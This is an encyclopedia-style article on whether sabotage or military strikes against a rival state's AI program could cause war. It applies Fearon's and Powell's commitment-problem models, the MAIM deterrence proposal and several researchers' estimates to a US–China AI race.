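# Sabotage or military strikes against a rival's AI program as a cause of war between states

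## What an attack on an AI program is, and why it could matter for war

An attack on an AI program is an attempt by one state to damage, delay or destroy another state's capacity to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Debate about such attacks grew quickly in 2025, mostly about the United States and China. The main concern is that the victim may retaliate, the attacker may respond in turn, and two nuclear-armed states may end up at war.

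Suppose Chinese intelligence officers learn that an American company will start training a new AI model in six weeks. The training will fill a single very large data center, and sources inside the company expect the finished system to do AI research better than the company's own staff. Analysts in Beijing conclude that the United States would then pull ahead so fast that China could never catch up, in weapons or in anything else. The leadership can wait and hope that the analysts are wrong or that spies can steal the result, or it can offer Washington a bargain. It can also interfere by sending hackers to corrupt the work, paying someone to cut the site's power lines, or firing missiles at the building. Any of these attacks might fail or bring American retaliation. But if the leadership does nothing and the analysts are right, it may have no later chance to keep the United States from pulling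 ahead.

### Basic terms

A state's AI program is its whole capacity to build advanced AI: data centers, chips, power supply, staff, know-how and existing models, whether the government owns them or, as in the United States, private companies do. A training run is the computation that produces a model. Thousands of specialized chips process huge quantities of data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, so if an attacker wrecks a data center after the run has ended, the victim may be able to restore the model from a backup.

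The fears concern AI systems far more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be vastly better than people at nearly all of them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because an AI that does AI research could help to build a better successor, which could then build a better one still. A fast version of this loop is usually called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and his co-authors allow that the change might come slowly enough for states and societies to adapt.

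Strategists care about the speed because a fast loop could turn a small lead into a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. That is a demanding condition, because a state with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a first strike. The holder would need a way to stop that retaliation, such as finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers or building a missile defense that lets nothing through.

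In an arms race, states build up their strength in response to one another. A security dilemma often drives the race. One state's efforts to feel safer make another less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up less secure, even if neither wanted to attack. For example, an American laboratory that speeds up out of fear of China gives Chinese planners a reason to speed up too.

### Kinds of attack

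Sabotage is deliberate damage by covert or cyber means, short of open armed force. For example, malicious code could quietly spoil a training run. A strike is an open attack with weapons such as missiles, drones or bombs, for instance a missile salvo against a data center. Attribution, which means establishing who was responsible with enough confidence to act, is usually harder after sabotage than after a missile salvo.

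Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ranks ways China could attack American AI development, from least to most severe, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The mildest are cyberattacks, followed by unattributed sabotage, such as hiring American criminals to cut fiber-optic cables or blow up data centers. Next come frequent assassinations of leading researchers, then conventional missile strikes, then tactical nuclear strikes. The most severe are nuclear detonations high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics across much of the country. Delaney thinks the most severe attacks are much less likely than the mildest.

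Attacks can also be divided into preventive and pre-emptive ones. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when the rival is not about to attack. A standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, which was meant to keep Iraq from getting its first nuclear weapon. A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an assault that the attacker believes is about to come. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force on the ground in June 1967, though historians still argue about how imminent the danger was.

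By these definitions the attack in the opening example would be preventive, however soon the training run was due to start, because Beijing expects a gain in American strength in six weeks, and an American assault might never follow. Writers on AI often blur the distinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed in 2025 that states could deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, call such sabotage both "preventive" and "preemptive". Delaney also writes of "pre-emptive" attacks in a scenario where no invasion is imminent. The choice of word matters because pre-emption sounds much more like self-defense.

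The AI program is the obvious target, but a state could instead attack the armed forces that the program would strengthen. A government that can't reach its rival's data centers, or believes that copies of the model's weights are already safe in a dozen places, might decide to fight the rival's military while it still has a chance of winning. Sabotaging a training run could, if all went well for the attacker, delay the shift in power without a battle, while attacking the rival's forces would start a war immediately.

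Most of the literature treats the state that is falling behind as the attacker. Delaney does too, but notes that China and the United States could swap roles, or that Russia could take China's place. He argues that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. A leader would attack to keep its lead. If a rival is close behind and improving quickly, through its own research or stolen model weights, the leader's advantage may last only months, and disabling the rival's data centers would prolong it. A leader has less reason to be desperate than a state that fears for its survival, but it may have better means of attack if its AI is good at breaking into computer networks.

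### The argument in five premises

The case for taking this danger seriously comes down to a chain of claims:

1. Advanced AI may shift power between states sharply.
2. The state that stands to lose cannot trust promises about how the winner will behave afterwards.
3. That state can do something about it, by disabling the rival's AI program or by fighting before the shift is complete.
4. The victim will respond.
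5. The response may grow into war.

Critics dispute every one of them, and a weak link anywhere lowers the risk of the whole.

The essay *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats even the possibility that AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage as a claim that needs defending, though many people who talk about a race assume it. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney similarly thinks that an AI-assisted attempt to disable a large nuclear arsenal would probably miss some of it, leaving potentially dozens of warheads for retaliation. He adds that the size of the gap between two countries' AI matters more than when each reaches superintelligence. A one-week lead may not matter much, and a country whose AI always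 stays nearly as good as its rival's is unlikely to lose its independence. However, automated research might widen a small gap very fast. Nobody has seen a full intelligence explosion, so both sides are extrapolating.

If the gap does open, the leader could promise to leave the other side alone. But a state that will be stronger later has no way to bind itself now, which theorists of war call a commitment problem. Delaney observes that the United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments it saw as challenging its core interests, and that ordinary international pressure would no longer restrain it once it held a decisive advantage. He suggests that the United States could write into the specifications of its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and that they must block any attempt to build a successor without the same safeguard. However, he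 doubts that Washington would bind itself so tightly.

A dominant United States might not want to crush China. Even if it won, doing so could be expensive in lost trade and resources diverted from growth, and any part of the Chinese arsenal that survived could put American cities at risk. But Beijing would have to rely on Washington reaching that conclusion, with China's survival at stake.

Whether a threatened state attacks a rival's AI program depends partly on whether an attack would work and partly on whether its leaders take the danger seriously. Delaney describes the chips for advanced AI as very centralized at present, and so relatively easy to sabotage or destroy, but a country that expected an attack could move them into hardened underground sites or spread a training run over many places. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science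 fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence of it, and leaders who don't believe in the danger will not risk a war to stop it. Delaney notes that influential people in China appear more skeptical than their American counterparts that the present kind of AI will scale to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be caught unprepared and not attack.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, depends on the same conditions as the path to war: a sharp shift in power, distrust and a workable means of attack. The two lead to opposite conclusions because they assume different responses from the victim. In Delaney's restatement, MAIM also needs the United States to back down rather than risk a world war. The path to war needs it to hit back. Delaney sees reasons for either response. American voters don't rank world dominance among their priorities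 and would much prefer to avoid a nuclear war. But giving in to sabotage may look weak, and hawks may win the argument in Washington. Officials may also think the threat is a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

Delaney's rough odds for these steps begin with a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he puts the chance of Chinese attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent, and the chance that the United States then backs down at about 60 percent. Multiplying these gives roughly 25 percent, his estimate of the chance that MAIM describes what will actually happen. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance of a damaging Chinese attack after which the United States does *not* back down. This is not the probability of war, because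 the United States might refuse to yield by rebuilding underground without fighting. The figure also leaves out attacks that fail to cause a six-month delay, which can provoke retaliation too. All of these estimates rest on one researcher's judgments.

The last step is escalation, a gradual or sudden rise in the scale or severity of a conflict. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other, which is the best evidence that an exchange of sabotage would stay limited. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think leaders might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney warns that because AI sites are closely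 tied to the rest of the economy and to military power, the victim may see an attack on them as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that an AI race could lead to preventive war predates the present debate. Bostrom's 2014 book discusses decisive strategic advantage and the possibility that a state would use force to keep a rival from gaining one. Scholars of international relations came to the subject late. Rendall and colleagues say that in recent years these scholars have written overwhelmingly about narrow AI, meaning systems limited to particular domains.

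In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely for superintelligence and then use part of its lead to make the technology safe. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not launch a preventive war to stop this.

A similar proposal soon came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an official body that reports to Congress every year on what economic relations with China mean for national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* (2024) was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The Commission wanted broad multiyear contracting authority so that the government could fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the AI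 supply chain a "DX Rating", which puts orders for them ahead of others. It defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence on most other definitions. The Commission only advises Congress, but a planner in Beijing could reasonably read its public call to race as evidence of American intentions.

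A few months later, in 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argued that a state racing for dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper reached well beyond academic readers because Schmidt had run Google and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Delaney's institute wrote critical replies, and much of the later debate about attacks on AI programs started from that exchange.

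It is uncertain how far the United States and China are really racing to build superintelligence. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign in China's public statements or conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to it. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who traces the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence and lasting dominance almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. The United States has also kept loosening its export controls on advanced chips, which a government determined above all to win would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race could become self-fulfilling, because China may feel compelled to compete if it comes to believe it is in one.

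## Why a coming shift in power can make an attack look rational

Wars are expensive, and governments usually know that before they start one. If Beijing and Washington could foresee how a war over AI would end, both would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked what stops governments that know war is expensive from reaching such a deal. Much of the later work on preventive war, including the work on AI, starts from his answer.

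Fearon illustrates the puzzle with two people who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or they can pay $20 each to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. Similarly, suppose state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B, relative to the value of what they are disputing. Both sides prefer peace as long as A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B, which Fearon calls the bargaining range. This range exists whenever war is costly, provided that the states don't like gambling for its own sake and can divide the stake finely enough.

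Some prizes look impossible to divide, and control of the first superintelligence might be one of them. Fearon doubted that indivisible stakes explain many wars, because states can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell pointed out that two states could award even an indivisible prize by lottery, with the same odds as a war and none of the destruction. But the loser could refuse to accept the result.

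That leaves two reasons why rational governments might fail to reach a deal. They may have private information and reasons to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

### Private information

If both of Fearon's bargainers felt certain of winning, each would value the fight at $80, and no split of $100 could satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its strength, or to hide it and keep the advantage of surprise. In Fearon's model, an announcement with no downside for the speaker doesn't change the other side's demands, because a weak state would make the same announcement.

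Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, but it couldn't use this knowledge to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have helped Russia stop the plan from working.

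A government with a breakthrough in AI would face the same difficulty. To prove that it had a much better training method, it would have to reveal the method or show what the resulting model could do, and either would warn the rival. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and notes that outsiders can see some parts of an AI program far better than others. Analysts can count data centers in satellite images and estimate their capacity, but they can't see which algorithms run inside or how capable the unreleased models are. Delaney expects this uncertainty to grow as companies keep their best models internal for longer, although well-placed spies would reduce it.

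Even without secrecy, American and Chinese analysts could read the same published research and disagree about whether current methods will lead to superintelligence. Fearon attributes such disagreements to the limits of human reasoning in a complicated world, so sharing secrets might not settle them.

Better information doesn't always make war less likely. Powell gives the example of Britain in the late 1930s. British leaders were unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and they became more willing to fight as they learned more, because they concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him. Delaney thinks more openness about AI capabilities would probably lower the risk of war, but he worries that a government that learned how far ahead its rival was might become more frightened.

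### Promises that the stronger side will not keep

Suppose now that both governments know everything about each other's strength. A deal can still fail if one of them will be stronger later.

Fearon models two states that divide a benefit again and again. In each round the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability p₁ in the first round and with a higher probability, p₂, in every later round. It would like to promise generous terms for those later rounds, so that the declining state doesn't attack now. But once it is stronger, it will do better to demand as much as the declining state will bear without fighting, and the declining state knows this from the start. The most that peace can bring the declining state is the whole benefit in the first round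 and poor terms ever after. It does better to attack when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is the declining state's cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that both states give to each round compared with the one before. Put roughly, an attack pays if the coming loss of power is large compared with the cost of war.

In this model, a state can decide to attack even though neither side has misjudged the other, and neither needs to be unusually aggressive. Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq was never going to invade the United States after Kuwait, but an Iraq that dominated the oil market could have demanded a great deal. Similarly, China could fear that American superintelligence would let the United States make demands over Taiwan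 or trade that China could no longer refuse, even if it didn't expect an American invasion.

German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power. Russia could have promised not to push too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise after its army had grown. The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. Fearon, however, thinks that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914 but didn't cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way.

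### A two-round illustration

A two-round game with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. In each round, two states divide a benefit worth 1. Both value the second-round benefit slightly less, at 0.9, so the two benefits together are worth 1.9. The rising state proposes each division, and the winner of a first-round war keeps both benefits. The declining state would win such a war with probability 0.7, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.2. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.2 = 1.13 to the declining state.

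If the declining state waits, the rising state can give it at most the whole first benefit, worth 1. In the second round, the declining state's chance of winning changes to p, so a war would be worth p − 0.2 to it, and the rising state will offer that much. If p is below 0.2, fighting would be worse for the declining state than getting nothing, so the rising state can offer nothing. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × max(0, p − 0.2).

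| Later chance of winning (p) | Cost of war | Value of attacking now | Most that waiting can bring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.27 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 2 | −0.67 | 1.00 | Wait |

The declining state can tolerate a drop in its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, because generous terms in the first round make up for it. If that chance later falls below about 0.34, even receiving the entire first-round benefit is not enough to compensate.

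When p falls to 0.1 and war costs 0.2, both states would still prefer a deal to war. For example, the rising state could hand over the first benefit and promise a fifth of the second. That deal would be worth 1.18 to the declining state and 0.72 to the rising state, which would get only 0.37 from war if its costs were also 0.2. But in the second round, the declining state can no longer punish a broken promise, so the rising state has no reason to hand over the fifth. The rising state could avoid this problem by giving away some of the source of its new strength beforehand. Fearon notes that European great powers sometimes did something similar by letting their rivals make matching gains.

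If the harm from war is set at 2, war is worse than losing everything in dispute, as most people would say of a nuclear war. An attack then makes no sense, however far the balance of power is about to shift against the attacker.

It is harder to say when sabotage would look rational. The attacker has to weigh everything it expects to lose, including through retaliation. A leadership may be willing to attack if it thinks it can spoil a training run without serious consequences, but it will hold back if it expects the exchange to end in nuclear war. Sabotage also gains less than victory in a war would, because it may only delay the rival.

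### How large and how fast the shift must be

Fearon's formula oddly implies that nearly any lasting shift in power leads to war when states are very patient, because δ is then close to 1 and the right-hand side is almost zero. The result arises partly because he treats the damage from war as a one-time loss, which is small next to an endless series of benefits, and partly because he lets the rising state make every offer.

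Powell changes both assumptions. In his version, war destroys a fraction d of all the benefits from then on, and the declining state makes the offers. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ, a sufficiently patient declining state attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, an attack is worthwhile only if the rival's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

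This argument is reassuring about nuclear powers only if war will be as destructive after the shift as before it. The declining state can expect tolerable terms later only because its stronger rival will still want to avoid the damage of a war. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could win with almost no damage to itself, so it would have much less reason to compromise.

Powell also gives a general condition, which he uses to explain coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. Let M₁(t) be what the rising state could secure for itself by fighting in round t, and M₂(t) what the declining state could secure. Let B be the value of everything they have to divide from then on. Bargaining must break down when

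δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left-hand side is how much more the rising state will be able to take by force one round later. The right-hand side is what the two states save by not fighting. The rising state can hand over all of the current benefit, but it can't credibly promise to give up anything it will later be strong enough to take. If the most it can credibly offer is less than what the declining state can win by fighting now, the declining state fights.

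Powell compares one round with the next, so the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If a shift takes twenty years, the rising state can make up for each of its rival's small losses with a small concession. It may not have time to do this if the same shift takes a few months, which could happen if automated AI research suddenly widened a small lead.

Sometimes a concession itself shifts the balance. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, in large part because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Chips could pose a similar problem in talks about AI, since a state that gave them up to satisfy its rival would be weaker the next time they bargained. Powell's analysis suggests that states can make such concessions peacefully if each one shifts the balance only slightly. Bargaining breaks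 down if a single concession raises the rival's chance of winning by more than about d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stake that war would destroy. If that share is a fifth, the threshold is again 25 percentage points.

### Investment that a rival can only partly see

Governments and companies choose to build AI programs, but models of preventive war often treat a shift in power as something that happens to states, for example because one economy grows faster than another. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues that most large and rapid shifts come from deliberate military investments, and that this changes when to expect war.

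They conclude that peace prevails if a rival can observe the investment perfectly, because a state won't begin a build-up that it knows would provoke a preventive war. If the state can hide the investment, however, it may try to finish in secret and confront its rival with the result. The rival knows this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence that a build-up is under way.

In the two-round game, a state can be strongly tempted to invest in AI secretly. Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war will stay at 0.7 unless the state invests, which would cut it to 0.1. Ignoring the cost of the investment itself, a state that doesn't invest must leave its rival 1.13, the value of an attack, and keeps the remaining 0.77. If it invests openly, the rival attacks and the state gets only 0.37, less than if it had not invested. If it invests secretly and the rival suspects nothing, it keeps 0.32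 in the first round and takes the whole of the second benefit, for a total of 1.22.

If the rival can do the same calculation, it will soon become suspicious. Suppose it gets the whole first-round benefit, the most generous offer possible, and must decide whether to wait or attack. Waiting is worth 1.00 if the other state is secretly investing and 1.45 if it isn't. An attack is worth 1.13 either way, so the rival attacks only if it thinks the chance of secret investment is above about 71 percent. If the first-round offer is only 0.8 of the benefit, that threshold falls to about 27 percent. At either threshold, a government can calculate correctly and still attack a country that was never about to pull ahead.

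AI programs mix visible and hidden investment. A rival can watch a data center go up for months, which leaves time to threaten or negotiate. If engineers find a much better algorithm and run it in existing data centers, satellite images won't show it. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, the better algorithm is more likely to lead to war, even if the new data center would shift power by the same amount.

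Uncertainty about how far power will shift can also make states less likely to attack. Many models assume that everyone knows the size of the shift. In the *Peaceful Uncertainty* model, states estimate it and keep revising their estimates. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than older models predict. *Peaceful Uncertainty* also found support for this in tests on actual power shifts and wars.

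States may also be unsure about each other's goals. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that can contain its rival in limited ways short of war. A hostile rival then has less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state can therefore hold off from preventive war even when it expects a large shift in power. In this model, preventive war is rational only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

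*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular dispute ended in war to explaining why a coin came up heads. Such a theory can identify situations in which an attack is more likely, but it can't predict whether China or the United States will attack in a given year.

### When the leader attacks, and when both sides want to go first

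The "declining" state in these models is the one whose position will get worse, and it may be the stronger one today. In the two-round game, it would win a war now with probability 0.7. The same reasoning therefore applies to an AI leader that expects to be overtaken, which may attack while its advantage still makes success likely.

Powell describes a related motive, the expense of deterrence. In a 1953 message to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to consider starting a war "at the most propitious moment". Eisenhower apparently believed deterrence would work but feared the United States couldn't afford it forever. A country that had to outspend its rivals on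 AI every year to feel safe might start to think the same way. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, so even a president who takes this argument seriously may not act on it.

There is a separate danger if both sides would gain by striking first. Neither state has to be in decline for this to happen. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would like best of all to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them. Let p_f be state A's chance of winning if it attacks first, and p_s its chance if B does. Neither side can trust any peaceful division of the stake when

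p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

In Powell's version, striking first raises either side's chance of winning by f, and war destroys a share d of the stake. Peace between patient states breaks down when 2f(1 − d) > d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, a first-strike advantage of more than 12.5 percentage points is enough for peace to break down. Powell sees this as another kind of power shift, because a state that decides to talk gives its rival the opportunity to strike first and so makes the rival stronger.

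AI could make striking first look advantageous if each side came to believe that a surprise cyberattack would shut down the other's data centers or military networks before the other could respond. But Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to start a war on their own. European leaders in 1914 seem to have held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, yet they had been at peace with the same weapons before July. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages narrow the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes secrecy and mistrust more likely to lead to war.

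These calculations all treat a state as a single decision-maker. Powell also considers a government that shares its country's wealth with a domestic rival and wants to stay in office. If fighting improves its chances of keeping power, it may choose war even when peace would be better for each country as a whole. Such a war is more likely when the losses from fighting are small, the chance of victory is high and control of the government is very valuable to whoever has it.

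### Would rivals see a threat or a product?

Delaney thinks superintelligence would create an unusually severe commitment problem, because a state with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the loss of trade and military partners that deters governments from breaking agreements today. Delaney considers it more likely than not that a country that developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. Even now, the threat of losing partners doesn't always make a promise believable, as Ukraine's demand for security guarantees in any settlement with Russia shows.

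He thinks rivals would accept a superintelligence if its owner could guarantee to leave other countries alone and share the new wealth, since they would find that far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. But he sees no reliable way to give such a guarantee today, so after the exercise he thought a war caused by AI was more likely than he had before.

Two readers disagreed with his essay in the comments. One had looked into the question and put the chance of a decisive advantage below 10 percent. He thought governments would probably be skeptical too, and would not see a rival's superintelligence as grounds for an attack. The other expected even superintelligence to look mostly like "a benign commercial product", with military uses that would be hardly visible at first and spread slowly. To a rival, this would look more like armed forces gradually adopting computers than like the arrival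 of nuclear weapons. He said this might change if a great power built gigantic armies of robots.

If the commenters are right about how governments will react, the commitment problem may never lead to an attack, even if the shift in power is real. Leaders who see only a better chatbot will think their own position is unlikely to collapse, so in the two-round game they will wait rather than attack.

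Some evidence suggests that calling an AI program commercial wouldn't reassure Beijing. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the superhuman Go-playing program built by Google-owned DeepMind. The Chinese researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. They had some reason to, since the American government can buy what private laboratories build. Patell and Guest point to recent Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million.

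Still, a government can regard an American company as an arm of the state without being ready to risk a war over its next model. Patell and Guest list three claims an adversary might doubt: that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders thought the first claim 80 percent likely, and each later claim 80 percent likely if the earlier ones were true. They would put the probability that all three are true at about 51 percent. That is below the 71 percent at which the declining state attacks after a generous offer, but above the 27 percent at which it attacks after a less generous one. At 50 percent for each claim, the probability falls to about 13 percent, and the declining state waits after either offer.

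## Which conditions in an AI race raise or lower the pressure to attack

In models of preventive war, a state may attack if it expects a large and rapid loss of power and can't trust its rival's promises. An AI race could put a state in that position, but only if its leaders believe that AI will shift power that sharply and that an attack would help. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both judgments.

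### What an attacker would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from the revised version:

1. what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
2. how effective the different ways of preventing it would be
3. how much each of them would cost
4. whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable

Conflict here includes excessive demands from a rival that has grown stronger, as well as war.

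In their view, the pressure to attack is greater if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and greater still if they expect the change to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. Suppose an American company builds AGI, but the US military needs ten years to work it into its weapons, logistics and planning. China would have ten years to build or copy its own AGI, and little reason to risk a war. If the company's AI instead produced a much better successor within months, and the successor transformed weapons and factories almost as fast, Chinese leaders might think they had no time to catch up.

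Theft could also shorten a lead. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, writes in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the leading companies are far from ready to stop sophisticated state attackers from stealing their work. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by their computing power. A government that can steal a model has less need to destroy it. But easy theft would also make a monopoly short-lived, which could tempt the leader to attack the data centers where a thief would run the stolen model.

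The second and third variables depend partly on what the potential victim does. If a country's progress relies on ever-larger computing sites, Burdette and Demelash suggest that it invest in dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers, so that no attacker can stop the program by hitting a few of them. An attack would then take more resources and do less to slow the program.

Burdette and Demelash think leaders might risk an attack only if they believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that this would leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them, and that force could prevent it without setting off a general war that destroyed them anyway.

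Some invented numbers show how demanding this combination is. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that American AGI will shift power decisively, a 60 percent chance that the United States would exploit such a shift ruthlessly, and a 30 percent chance that an attack now would prevent that. Multiplying these gives 9 percent, so an attack makes sense only if its expected harm to China is less than 9 percent of what China would lose under a ruthless United States. If nuclear war would be twice as bad for China as American domination, a 5 percent chance of causing it is an expected harm of 10 percent of that loss, so China would hold back.

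Uncertainty about AGI can make leaders more or less willing to attack, according to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical Risks in a Race to Artificial General Intelligence"). Leaders who can't rule out a catastrophe may feel strong pressure to act before it is too late. But they may also refuse to take a great risk when they don't know how large or how close the danger is. In the example, doubt about AGI lowers the first figure, and doubt about whether an attack would work lowers the third.

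Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma in advising governments, because leaders who understand how powerful AI could become may be more likely to attack, while those who dismiss the possibility may prepare for none of its dangers. Rendall and colleagues warn that dismissive leaders may underestimate the danger of losing control of their own AI.

### Why a monopolist may be the likelier attacker

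The four variables suggest why a state that already has AGI should be more likely to attack, even though the state without it has more to fear. Before anyone has AGI, a state that wants to stop a rival has to risk war based on a forecast. Once a state has AGI, its leaders have seen what the technology can do, and they may be much more confident that a second AGI power would threaten them. Their AI may also give them better means of attack.

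Suppose the United States has AGI and China is close to getting it. American leaders think it 90 percent likely that Chinese AGI would deprive them of a decisive advantage and, if so, 60 percent likely that China would exploit this. They put the chance that an attack would prevent it at 60 percent, twice as high as in the Chinese example. Multiplying these three probabilities gives about 32 percent, more than three times the Chinese figure.

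This doesn't settle the matter, because the United States would have less at stake than China. Losing its monopoly may leave it with a rival of equal power, whereas a China without AGI could come under American domination. Suppose the expected harm to either country from launching an attack is a tenth of the harm that domination would do to China. The United States would then attack only if losing its monopoly would be at least 31 percent as bad for it as domination would be for China.

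Instead of attacking, a monopolist could use its lead to improve its defenses, or offer to share some of the gains if the rival stopped short of AGI. If its advantage were decisive, threats alone might force the rival to stop. The leader would probably be most tempted to attack if its monopoly were valuable but fragile, so that it could hurt its rival now but expected to lose that ability soon.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos* treats the periods before and after AGI arrives as parts of the same problem. Its typology covers leaders who fear that a competitor is about to win and leaders whose country has won and now faces challengers. By this account, a state that reaches AGI first without provoking an attack may still face a dangerous period, when it must decide whether to attack its challengers.

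### Would nuclear weapons still protect the state that falls behind?

A state losing the AI race has much less reason to attack if it can rely on its nuclear weapons. In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection, Fearon, whose 1995 article set out the commitment problem, doubts that AGI would end the nuclear revolution. He uses that term to mean that the major powers can destroy one another's cities and can't reliably defend their own. He thinks invading a nuclear-armed state would remain dangerous as long as it could still hit back at a few of the invader's cities, however good the invader's AGI-controlled drones were.

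Fearon tests this claim by imagining threats and looking for countermeasures. An AGI might hack into a rival's nuclear command system, but the rival could isolate that system from outside networks. It might also build a perfect missile defense, although Fearon doubts that physics and engineering allow it. Even then, the rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the country in advance, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, though he concedes that an AGI able to detect every device would be remarkable.

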